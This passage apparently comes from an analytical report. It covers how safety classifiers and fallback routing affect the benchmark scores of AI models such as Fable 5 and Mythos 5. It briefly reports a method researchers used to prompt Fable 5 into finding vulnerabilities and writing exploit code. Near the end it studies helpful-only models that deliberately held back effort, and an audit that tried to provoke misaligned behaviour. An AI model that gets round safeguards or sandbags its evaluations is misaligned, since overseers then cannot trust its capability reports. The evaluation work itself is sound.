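The margin is therefore about ±4.5 points, so the effect could be anywhere from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 8.2. Per diverted trial, the range is from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 39. A loss is more likely than not, but the published averages don't establish that the classifiers lowered the score.

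A margin of ±4.5 points is about the widest that chance could produce for the loss on these 89 tasks. It treats the trials as independent, which counts differences in difficulty between tasks as chance, even though both arms used the same tasks. If those differences account for half of the variation in results, the margin shrinks to ±3.2 points and the gap of 3.7 points is just outside it. The margin might be wider than ±4.5 points for similar tasks in general. For example, if the whole loss fell on three or four tasks, another set of 89 might easily contain none like them.

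Readers would need the number of passes on each task in each arm to calculate the right margin. Anthropic could presumably produce an 89-row table of these counts from its existing records.

The summary table lists 88.0%, but no number of passes out of 445 rounds to that figure, since 391 is 87.9% and 392 is 88.1%. The system card's text gives 88%, so the table may just add a zero to a rounded number. In that case the gap could be anything from 3.2 to 4.2 points, which matters little next to a margin of ±4.5.

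Differences between test set-ups could matter more. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83% on Anthropic's computers and 81% when the benchmark's maintainer ran it with the same harness and effort setting. That two-point difference, with no change of model or classifier, is more than half the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic ran both of those models itself, which should have removed most of this problem.

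The gap is larger than expected from Opus 4.8's overall score, which was 5.3 points below Mythos 5's. If the diverted trials had been typical and Opus 4.8 had started them from scratch, Fable 5 would have lost about 1.1 points (20.9% of 5.3). The remaining 2.6 points are slightly more than one standard error, so they may be due to chance. Opus 4.8 may also be unusually weak on the kinds of task that classifiers block, or taking over partway through a trial may have hurt its performance.

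A third arm, with the fallback model working alone, can separate these last two explanations. Let $\bar o_B$ be the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked items when it does them from the start. Then

$$\bar u_B-\bar c_B=(\bar u_B-\bar o_B)+(\bar o_B-\bar c_B)$$

The first part is the loss from using a weaker model, and the second is the loss from the handover. The second can be negative, because the fallback model may continue from good work already done. Anthropic already has this third arm, so it could also answer this question with the same item-level table.

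### The other pairs

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. OSWorld tests whether it can operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The table lists the capability benchmarks for which Anthropic gives a score for each configuration. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores come from Anthropic's September system card.

| Benchmark | Models | Classifiers off | Classifiers on | Gap |
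|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

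The SWE-bench gaps are small compared with the rounding. Opus 4.8 scores well below Mythos 5 on both versions, by 11.1 points on Pro and 6.9 on Verified, so frequent fallback would probably have shown up in the scores. If the diverted trials were of average difficulty, the 0.3-point gap on Pro means that about 3% of trials went to Opus 4.8, and the 0.5-point gap on Verified means about 7%. But Fable 5's scores are given as whole numbers, so that share could be anywhere from 0% to 7% on Pro and from 0% to 14% on Verified.

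SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems with five trials each, so the margin on its gap is only about ±1.2 points, and a loss of more than 2 points is unlikely. Fable 5's classifiers apparently reduced performance on ordinary bug-fixing very little, even in June, when they were broadest.

The strongest evidence of a loss comes from comparing Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. With 660 trials for Mythos and 990 for Fable, the margin of error is ±4.8 points, so the loss is between 0.3 and 9.9 points. The benchmark's 66 tasks emphasize science and engineering, including computational biology, which is likely to trigger Fable's classifiers. Anthropic gives no fallback rate for the benchmark, so the loss per diverted trial cannot be calculated.

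The earlier pair of models gives less convincing evidence on the same benchmark. Anthropic measured Fable 5 at 42.0%, but the public leaderboard lists it at 44.5% in the same harness, with five trials per task. The gap to Mythos 5 is 3 points using Anthropic's figure and about half a point using the leaderboard's.

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points, which match the formula for independent trials. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a similar benchmark of 70 research tasks, it reports 3.5 to 4.5 points, about twice what that formula would give. Anthropic explains that any given model solves two-thirds of those tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 errors seem to leave out that uncertainty. This is a problem for anyone generalizing from a single score, but less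 of one for a paired gap, where most of the differences in task difficulty cancel.

The two system cards provide some further pairs, although they are weaker evidence. In June, Mythos 5 scored 92.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages. The September card lists 86.6% under "Claude Fable 5/ Mythos 5". That is probably Fable 5's score, because the same column gives 80 for SWE-bench Pro, which was Fable 5's score in June. With five trials per problem, luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 5.6 points. Either the classifiers or some change in the test between June and September caused it. A change in the test seems at least as likely, because the other SWE-bench gaps are small. The score on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, also fell, from 66.0% to 63.3%.

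These gaps shouldn't be applied to the current models. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on finding known software flaws and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3%. Because these are different models, the difference between their scores doesn't measure the capability lost to the classifiers. Opus 5.5's score isn't the fallback score either, because Fable 5.2's blocked cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

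### When every item is blocked

If the classifiers block every item and blocks count as wrong, the model scores zero and the loss is its entire unfiltered score. If a fallback model answers the blocked items instead, the blended score is the fallback model's score, and the loss is the original model's unfiltered score minus that score.

Fable 5's cybersecurity tests come close to comparing the same model with and without its classifiers. Anthropic says that the classifiers fired consistently on all of these tests, and it published no Fable 5 scores because they would be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic reports in its launch announcement that Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks with fallback turned off. The scores of the other two models show the loss with fallback turned on.

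| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw and using it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| Firefox 147: turning a known crash into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |

The block rate is nearly the same in all three rows, but the loss ranges from about 6 to 80 points, depending entirely on how far the fallback model is behind.

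The implied losses are only approximate, because a block does not always come at the start of a run. On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome exploits, Anthropic's classifiers fired after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. A fallback model that took over then would start from a stronger model's work, so it might do a little better than it would alone.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, also normally blocks some cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic directs people who need the model for security work to a verification program. Anthropic turned all safeguards off for the ExploitBench scores, and probably did the same for Opus 4.8 on the tests in the table. If so, an unverified customer whose request falls back from Fable 5 could get less help than Opus 4.8's scores suggest, and so lose more capability than the table implies.

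A better way of pairing is to run the classifiers over the same attempts without letting them stop anything. Anthropic may have done this with Mythos 5's attempts on ExploitBench. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and Mythos 5's own test also had 410 (41 flaws, with five trials in each of two set-ups). However, a separate Fable 5 run of the same size would give the same total.

The classifier can run in what software engineers call shadow mode, where it records each point at which it would have fired but lets the model continue. A single run then gives both scores. The unfiltered score uses the results of the complete trials, and the filtered score counts every flagged trial as a failure. Because both scores come from the same run, random variation between runs can't affect the difference between them. In the 100-item example, this would guarantee a result of 12 items lost and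 none gained.

To get a blended score this way, the evaluator copies the task's state at the flagged step and has the fallback model finish the copy while the tested model finishes the original. This takes less compute than a second full run when few trials are flagged. It is also more informative than rerunning only the blocked trials. A fresh trial may take a different path and never reach the step that triggered the classifier, so it doesn't show how the blocked trial would have ended.

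### Checking the unblocked items

Dividing a gap by the block rate assumes that the classifiers don't affect the trials they let through. An evaluator with item-level results can test this by comparing average scores with and without the classifiers on the items that were never blocked. If the assumption holds, the difference should be zero, within the margin of error.

A clear difference means something other than recorded blocks affected the scores. The settings may have differed, or the harness may have missed some blocks or some answers from the fallback model. The developer may also be weakening the model without saying so. Fable 5's first safeguard for AI development work did this and left no trace in the records, but it could have shown up in such a comparison.

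Anthropic says Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 when there is no fallback. This is plausible because the weights are identical, but the company gives no separate scores for the undiverted trials. If Fable 5 scored one point lower than Mythos 5 on the undiverted Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials, the loss per diverted trial would fall from 18 points to 14.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is too small to detect an effect of that size, because its roughly 350 undiverted trials give a margin of nearly ±5 points. A larger benchmark on which the classifiers seldom fire would be a better test. The SWE-bench Verified pair can serve as a rough version of the check, even without item-level results. The two scores differ by 0.5 points, with a margin of ±1.2, so a large hidden effect on ordinary coding tasks is unlikely. This result doesn't rule out a safeguard aimed at one narrow kind of work that SWE-bench doesn't include.

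Comparing refusal rates can't replace this check. On a set of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% and Mythos 5 refused 0.03%. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with model switching turned on, so if a classifier wrongly blocked a prompt and Opus 4.8 answered it, the prompt would presumably count as answered. Fable 5's low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that its classifiers produced no false positives.

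### Where the pairs can mislead

Some published scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% and Fable 5 scored 57.9%. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with the documents supplied as extracted text. Databricks, which made the benchmark, tested Fable 5 with the documents supplied as images, and every model scores much lower that way. On Harvey's legal benchmark, Anthropic's summary gives Mythos 5's score on the public tasks and Fable 5's on a hidden set.

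The same test can run under different limits on the public and internal versions of a model. Anthropic warns that its no-tools scores on Humanity's Last Exam can't be reproduced through the public API, because some questions take longer than the API's one-hour limit. An outsider who ran Fable 5 on the exam would lose those answers and might attribute the loss to the classifiers. Most such mismatches make the classifiers' effect look too large, since the public version has the tighter limits. Anthropic checked for one such problem when it compared Fable 5.1 on the public API with Mythos 5 on an internal one, and found that the public output limit hadn't cut off any of Fable 5.1's answers.

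The effort setting can bias the gap in either direction. More effort usually raises scores, but Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best on the coding benchmark FrontierCode at medium effort. At higher settings it sometimes edited files outside the task, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

The two arms may also use different snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's abilities on early snapshots but tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Late changes in training are often small, but they could still be larger than a gap of 0.3 points, and there is no way to know in advance which arm they would favor.

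The arm with the classifiers off may still have some safeguards on. The summary of the September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", while the methods section describes it as having none. The methods section is the better guide to how Anthropic got its scores. At launch, however, Anthropic lifted only the cybersecurity safeguards for its first Mythos 5 customers and planned to lift only the biology and chemistry ones for selected researchers. Comparing either of these versions with Fable 5 would miss part of the total loss, but it would show how much of the loss comes from the classifiers lifted in that version.

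Perhaps the most serious bias is in which pairs get published. The average gap for the four June pairs is only about 1.1 points, and three of the four are coding benchmarks. Anthropic gave no Fable 5 scores for the cybersecurity tests or ProgramBench, where it expected the classifiers to block the work. It gave only Mythos 5's score on GPQA Diamond, where outside testing implies that Fable 5 refused around 40% of the questions. Anthropic explained the first two omissions, and nothing suggests it was hiding a loss. But the published pairs are mostly from subjects where the classifiers rarely trigger, so their average is too low to use as a general estimate.

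A paired gap also includes losses from blocks that the developer intended. Finding out how much of the 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is due to false positives would require reviewing the roughly 93 diverted trials by the policy standard or the harm standard. The false-positive loss is the sum of $D_i$ over the wrongly blocked items, divided by $n$. When a classifier blocks an item in only some of its trials, the sum should run over the wrongly blocked trials instead. This is possible with shadow mode, which records how each of those trials would have ended.

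## Comparing scores before and after a classifier changes

Outside evaluators can't switch off a company's classifiers, but they can test the same model before and after the company changes them. The clearest example is Fable 5, which returned to general use on July 1, 2026 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Its score fell by 19 points on one set of debugging tasks but barely changed on a set of office tasks. Such a comparison measures only the effect of the classifier change, not the whole capability loss, and anything else that changed between the tests can distort it.

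### Difference-in-differences

A filtered score is the unfiltered score minus the capability loss. If the weights stay the same, the unfiltered score $U$ should be the same on both dates. Let $F_0$ and $L_0$ be the filtered score and the loss before the change, and $F_1$ and $L_1$ the same quantities afterwards. Then

$$F_0-F_1=(U-L_0)-(U-L_1)=L_1-L_0$$

The drop in the score equals the increase in capability loss. Any loss the old classifiers already caused cancels out, so the evaluator has to estimate it another way.

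The drop also includes the effect of a slower server, a harness update or a new default setting. To remove these effects, the evaluator runs a second benchmark, the control, which the new classifier should leave alone. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. With $E$ for the exposed benchmark and $C$ for the control, the estimated effect of the new classifier is

$$\hat\Delta=(F_{E,0}-F_{E,1})-(F_{C,0}-F_{C,1})$$

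Suppose a harness update lowers scores on both benchmarks by 2 points, and the new classifier lowers the score on the exposed benchmark by another 10. The exposed benchmark then drops 12 points and the other drops 2, and the 10-point difference is due to the classifier.

The method assumes that, without the new classifier, both scores would have moved by the same number of points. This assumption can easily fail, for example because a shorter time limit hurts long tasks more than short ones. The control should therefore ideally resemble the exposed benchmark in length, tools and difficulty. But the more alike the two are, the more likely the new classifier is to block some of the control's items too, which makes the estimated effect too small.

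The control also adds noise, because the estimate now depends on four scores instead of two. If the runs are independent, the estimate's standard error is the square root of the sum of the four scores' squared standard errors.

### The July classifier

Anthropic trained the new classifier in response to a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic, the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The classifier was trained to block this behavior, and Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no false-positive rate.

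Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a customer with fallback turned on loses very little capability when the classifier blocks that work. Any large loss should come from other tasks that the classifier blocks and Opus 4.8 does less well. Ordinary debugging is an obvious candidate.

### Mercor's results

Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, tested Fable 5 in June and again after its return. APEX-SWE's software tasks cover integration (building and connecting systems) and observability (finding faults from logs and other records of a running system). APEX-Agents covers legal, banking and consulting work. The June APEX-SWE scores are from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), and the others are from its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Each score is the share of single attempts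 that succeeded.

| Benchmark | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

With APEX-Agents as the control, the new classifier lowered the observability score by 19.3 − 0.3 = 19.0 points. With integration as the control, the estimate is 17.3 points. Integration tasks are more like observability tasks than APEX-Agents tasks are, and Mercor publishes them in the same benchmark, but they also involve coding, so the new classifier may have blocked some of them.

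The observability result is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 300 trials per category, such as 100 tasks with three attempts each. If those trials are independent, the margin on the 19.3-point drop is ±7.7 points. Even if each task counts as a single observation, the margin is only about ±13 points. Subtracting the change on APEX-Agents, which Mercor ran four times on 480 tasks, widens the ±7.7 margin to about ±8.3. This puts the classifier's estimated effect between 11 and 27 points.

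The integration result is much less certain. Its margin is also nearly ±8 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of almost 10 points to a gain of almost 6. Mercor's description of the category as nearly steady is fair, but the data don't show that the classifier had no effect on it.

The size of the drop also gives a rough idea of how often the classifier fired. In June, Fable 5 was 26 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on observability, and in July it lost 19.3 of those points. If Opus 4.8's answers counted and the diverted trials were of average difficulty, about 74% of the trials must have gone to Opus 4.8. If Mercor counted fallbacks as failures, a block rate of 28% would explain the drop. Mercor says the new classifier sends blocked prompts to Opus 4.8, which suggests that it counted the fallback answers, but it doesn't report its scoring rule or the number of fallbacks.

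That number would be the best check on the explanation. If the classifier caused the drop, the lost points should be in trials with a fallback, and the other trials should score about as well as they did in June. Nearly all the added loss would then come from false positives, because Anthropic's published policy lists debugging as benign.

### Weak points in the comparison

Mercor ran its June tests before the public launch, and companies sometimes give early testers different safeguards. If Mercor tested a version with fewer classifiers, the drop in scores would reflect both the launch classifiers and the new one. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5 before release and did record fallbacks, so early access didn't always come without classifiers.

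Mercor's figures for the control, the original Fable 5, also differ between its two articles. In June, Mercor reported a score of 45.0% on APEX-Agents, with an average of 924,000 tokens and 22.6 steps per run. In July, it reported 43.6%, about 1.37 million tokens and 14.3 steps for the same model. Both articles say that the model solved 246 of the 480 tasks, and Mercor doesn't explain why the other figures changed. It may have rerun the model, changed the harness or counted the steps differently.

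Using 45.0% as the baseline makes little difference to the estimate. The control's fall becomes 1.7 points instead of 0.3, and the effect on observability becomes 17.6 points instead of 19.0. But the different baseline could mean that the test set-up changed. If Mercor changed its APEX-SWE harness too, the control might not show it.

Another model's scores on the exposed benchmark would be a useful second kind of control. If Opus 4.8 had also lost 19 points on observability, the cause would probably be the benchmark or the harness. Both of Mercor's articles report exactly 45.3% for Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE, but this looks like one result published twice, so it isn't evidence either way.

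Reduced reasoning is a less likely explanation. On APEX-Agents, the July version used about 6% fewer tokens than the original and took nearly the same number of steps. Both versions met 59.2% of the marking criteria on average. A general reduction in reasoning large enough to lower the debugging score by 19 points should also have affected long office tasks.

### BridgeBench

The company BridgeMind reported a far larger fall on its coding benchmark, BridgeBench, where the debugging score dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 after the re-release. BridgeBench scored every fallback as zero, and only three of its 12 TypeScript debugging tasks reached Fable 5.

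Those 12 tasks can't explain the 25.9 by themselves. With nine zeros, the other three would have to average

$$\frac{25.9\times 12}{3}=103.6$$

which is more than full marks. The score must therefore include other tasks, or come from something other than a plain average.

If the July score is a plain average over a larger set, the scores give a rough block rate. If BridgeBench had no fallbacks in June and Fable 5 did equally well on the tasks that reached it in July, then about 30% of the tasks (25.9/86.2) reached it in July, for a block rate of about 70%. Mercor's results imply a similar rate, 74%, if fallback answers counted. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the match may be a coincidence, but the classifier could have fired about equally often on both.

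In that case, most of the difference between a 19-point drop and a 60-point drop comes from the scoring. If Opus 4.8 had averaged 70 on BridgeBench's diverted tasks (an invented figure), counting its answers would have raised the July score to about 75, and the drop would have been 11 points instead of 60.

An earlier BridgeBench comparison failed for a more basic reason. In April 2026, BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had become much worse, because its accuracy on a test for made-up facts had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft compared the six tasks common to both runs and found only a drop from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabrication. BridgeMind had run each task once.

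The same mistake as in April could make a harmless classifier update look damaging, although no classifier was involved then. If the evaluator adds items between runs, the comparison should exclude them.

### The August biology update

In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in the other direction. It rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic says that in its own testing, biology fallbacks then fell by about 85% across its products. The announcement doesn't include benchmark scores from before or after the update.

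An 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't mean that Fable 5 regained 85% of the lost score. The amount regained is the old loss minus the new one:

$$L_0-L_1=b_0(\bar u_{B_0}-\bar c_{B_0})-b_1(\bar u_{B_1}-\bar c_{B_1})$$

$b_0$ and $b_1$ are the block rates before and after the update, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the sets of blocked items. As before, $\bar u$ is the tested model's unfiltered accuracy on a set and $\bar c$ is the score those items received. We can infer from Anthropic's figure that $b_1$ is about 15% of $b_0$ on the material Anthropic tested, but we can't infer the accuracies.

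The accuracies matter because the update mainly unblocked everyday health and educational questions, which the fallback model could often answer as well. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and a weaker model is likely to be furthest behind on professional work in those fields.

In a hypothetical test, the old classifier blocks 100 questions and the new one lets 85 through. On those 85, Fable 5 would get 95% right and Opus 4.8 would get 93%. On the 15 hard questions that stay blocked, Fable 5 would get 70% and Opus 4.8 would get 40%.

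| Scoring rule | Lost before | Lost after | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback answers count | 6.2 questions | 4.5 questions | 27% |
| Blocks count as wrong | 91.25 questions | 10.5 questions | 88% |

The same classifier update regains about a quarter of the loss under one rule and nearly all of it under the other. By the August announcement, the fallback model for Fable 5's blocked biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If Opus 5 got 50% of the hard questions right, the remaining loss in the first row would shrink from 4.5 questions to 3. An evaluator who ran the test before and after could easily mistake that 1.5-question gain for an effect of the classifier update.

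The 85% reduction also depends on the mix of requests Anthropic tested. It could be larger on a benchmark of textbook questions and almost zero on one made up of drug-development tasks. In September, LatchBio got answers from Fable 5.1 on only 7 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP. That was a newer model, so the result doesn't measure the August update directly, but it shows that a general figure is a poor guide to specialist work.

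### Unannounced changes

Anthropic announced the July and August changes, but a company can also adjust a classifier without announcing it, so a run between two known updates may be affected by a third. Whether this makes an estimate too high or too low depends on the adjustment. If Anthropic had loosened the new cybersecurity classifier a few days before Mercor's July run, Mercor's estimate would be too low for the classifier as first released.

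The account used for testing can also affect the block rate. On a help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that its work to reduce false positives includes considering account trust signals. If an evaluator runs the first test from a long-standing account and the second from a new one, the block rate could change even if the classifier has not. Using the same account for both runs is an easy precaution.

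Default settings can change too. Okoth reports that Opus 4.6's default effort level became medium some time after the model's February launch. An evaluator who relied on the default would have measured the effect of that change along with any change to the classifiers. Setting the effort level explicitly or keeping the old version of the harness for the second run avoids this problem.

A new model version makes the comparison harder because the weights and the safeguards can change together. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails and noted that it "does security work now". Either a looser classifier or a model that refuses less on its own might explain that. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but stop reasons from both versions would.

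Their test also shows that three runs per task can establish little about any one task. Even if a model went from no passes in three runs to three passes in three, a two-sided Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.10. With only 21 tasks, each one is also worth nearly 5 points of the total score.

To catch unannounced changes, an evaluator can send the same small set of requests every day and record the stop reasons. Borderline requests are the most useful, since a small adjustment to the classifier will affect them first. If blocks on a fixed set of 100 requests fall from 20 to 10, and no new items are blocked, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002. The set costs little to run because it needs no grading, but it cannot show how the score changed.

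### Dating the results

The name "Fable 5" covers at least three different systems, even though the weights stayed the same.

| Time of test | Announced safeguards | Likely effect on a filtered score |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Launch classifiers, with almost all biology blocked | Low in biology |
| From July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier added | Lower in debugging, still low in biology |
| From August 6 | Narrower biology classifier | Higher on everyday biology |

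A leaderboard that lists a June debugging score beside an August biology score describes a product that no customer could have used. Some June scores don't exist. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions. Without a score from before the change, an evaluator can't make a before-and-after comparison.

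The date recorded with a score should be the day of the test, since publication can come later. The announcement date of a classifier change may also be a day off. Anthropic announced the biology update on August 7, but one of its help pages dates it to August 6. Long runs need a recorded time for every trial, because a run from August 5 to August 8 would mix results from two classifiers. The evaluator can then split the trials at the change, or discard the earlier ones and run them again.

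## Testing versions of the model without safeguards

A before-and-after comparison shows only the effect of changing the classifiers. To measure how the model performs without any classifiers, an outside evaluator needs a non-public version, which only the developer can provide. This may be the released model with its classifiers off, the released model with some classifiers turned off for vetted users, or a helpful-only model. Comparing the released model's results with the classifiers on and off gives the capability loss directly. A helpful-only model also reveals abilities that the released model's own refusals hide, but it may differ from the released model in other ways. Anthropic did not measure how large any such differences were for Mythos 5.

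### What each version measures

Turning off the classifiers doesn't change the model's weights, so its own refusals remain. An exemption usually turns off the classifiers for only one subject, such as cybersecurity, so testing with it shows only part of the capability lost to false positives.

Making a helpful-only model changes the weights. Anthropic's June system card describes such versions both as models without harmlessness training and as models with their harmlessness "trained away". Skipping the training and reversing it could have different side effects. Reversing it means training the model further, which can disturb other abilities.

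The invented 100-item benchmark shows how much the results might differ. Suppose the cybersecurity and biology classifiers each made 10 of the 20 blocks, and that without the blocks the model would have got 7 of the cybersecurity items and 5 of the biology items right. Suppose also that the model itself refuses 4 of the unblocked items, and that a helpful-only version gets 3 of those 4 right but fails one item that the released model passes.

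| Version tested | What can still stop an answer | Score | Gain over the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, blocks count as wrong | All classifiers, model refusals | 68% | – |
| Exempt from the cybersecurity classifier | Biology classifier, model refusals | 75% | 7 points |
| All classifiers off | Model refusals | 80% | 12 points |
| Helpful-only, classifiers off | Refusals left over after retraining | 82% | 14 points |

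The capability loss is 12 points. An evaluator with only the exemption would estimate it at 7 points, and one with only the helpful-only model would estimate it at 14.

Let $F$ be the filtered score, $U$ the unfiltered score and $H$ the helpful-only score. Let $K$ be the score the released weights would get if they never refused. Then

$$H-F=(U-F)+(K-U)+(H-K)$$

The three terms are the loss from classifiers, the loss from model refusals, and the effect of all other differences between the two sets of weights. In the example they are 12, 3 and −1. Nobody can observe $K$, so $H$ and $U$ alone don't show how much of the gap between them comes from refusals.

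Classifiers and refusals can also hide the same ability. If a classifier blocks ten items that the model would have refused anyway, turning off the classifier doesn't raise the score. Retraining the model not to refuse while the classifier stays on doesn't raise it either, but doing both could raise it by up to ten items. The classifier takes nothing away from a customer on those items. But a risk assessor who saw only the score with classifiers off could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

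Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which is little evidence about its ability. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself, so the model lacked the ability as well as the willingness.

### The versions Anthropic tested

Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to test based on how often the ordinary model refused each kind of test. It tested AI research skills on the ordinary model, which generally did the tests without refusing. For cybersecurity, it used Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

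Refusals lowered the ordinary model's scores on some of the automated tests about known biological weapons, so Anthropic ran those tests on an earlier helpful-only version. It used the same version for expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, and for uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

Anthropic did not directly compare the earlier, helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, but says it expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible for two versions of one model, but it can't be confirmed from the scores. If the helpful-only version was less capable, its scores would understate what Mythos 5 could do.

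Anthropic could have checked this with tests it already had. The final model did most of the automated tests on novel biological weapons without refusing, because the tasks were fairly harmless. Running the helpful-only version on the same tasks would have shown the effect of the retraining and the earlier snapshot, without refusals affecting the results.

An evaluator can then subtract that effect from the gap on sensitive items. If the helpful-only version scored 2 points lower than the released model on neutral items and 5 points higher on sensitive ones, refusals would account for about 7 points. This assumes that the other differences between the versions affect scores equally on both kinds of item. The neutral set also has to be large. With 500 questions and scores near 80%, the margin of error on the difference could be as wide as ±5 points, although running both versions on the same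 questions should narrow it.

Evaluators can sometimes test the final model on harmless tasks instead of using a helpful-only model. In one exercise with the final model, Anthropic asked two-person teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic calls this the strongest single piece of evidence in its assessment of novel weapons.

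Six teams are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for specialists, and skill at protecting crops may not carry over to dangerous work. Using harmless tasks also avoids the model's refusals but not blocks by its classifiers. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology, so they would probably have blocked much of this exercise.

### Leftover refusals

A helpful-only model may still hold back. To check for this, Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 1,700 came from automated biology tests of the helpful-only version. The other 740 came from tests of the ordinary Mythos 5, with 240 on AI research and 500 on cybersecurity.

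Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, including cases where the tested model only considered them. The grader gave a second score for anything else unusual or concerning. A researcher followed up on the nine transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

| What the transcript showed | Number |
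|---|---|
| The helpful-only model considered refusing, then made a full effort | 6 |
| The helpful-only model decided not to push hard on the most harmful part of a task | 2 |
| The model declined to use a trick that would have inflated its score | 1 |

The eight cases of reluctance are about 0.5% of the 1,700 helpful-only transcripts, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 0.9%. Only two involved a decision to hold back. Even if those two answers had dropped from full marks to zero, the average score would have fallen by only about 0.1 points. Anthropic isn't sure the two answers were worse, because models make similar choices on that task for ordinary technical reasons.

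None of the nine was a refusal by the ordinary model. With no such refusals in 740 transcripts, the upper limit of the 95% interval for their rate is about 0.5%. This supports Anthropic's choice to run its cybersecurity tests on the ordinary model, since removing its refusals would probably have changed little.

These figures depend on how many cases the grader missed, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it. If it caught only one case in ten, the true number among the helpful-only transcripts would be about 80, or nearly 5%. A researcher could have tested this by reading 300 random unflagged transcripts. If none contained a case, the researcher could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the unflagged transcripts did.

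The check is best at finding reluctance that the model states. The grader would find it much harder to distinguish a model that quietly gave a weaker answer from one that didn't know a better answer. The cases may also be concentrated in a single test. If all eight came from a test with a hypothetical 170 transcripts, the rate on that test would be 4.7%.

Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking the reluctance had little effect. The model generally did the work even while voicing doubts. It was open about the limits of its answers, so expert testers would have noticed any hesitation and pushed past it. Several of the most important tests used harmless tasks.

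The point about expert testers doesn't apply to the automated tests, because no one is there to push back. The other two reasons are more convincing, although the evidence that the model did the work comes from the same transcripts the grader flagged.

Anthropic also looked for side effects of the retraining by having a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 try to provoke misaligned behavior in about 1,450 investigations of each version of Mythos 5. The helpful-only Mythos 5 still rarely misbehaved on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how consistently its actions matched its words, since it would say that helping was inappropriate and then help. The audit is useful evidence that the retraining didn't give the model unwanted goals, but it didn't measure benchmark performance, so it can't show that the two versions are equally capable.

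### Which way the errors run

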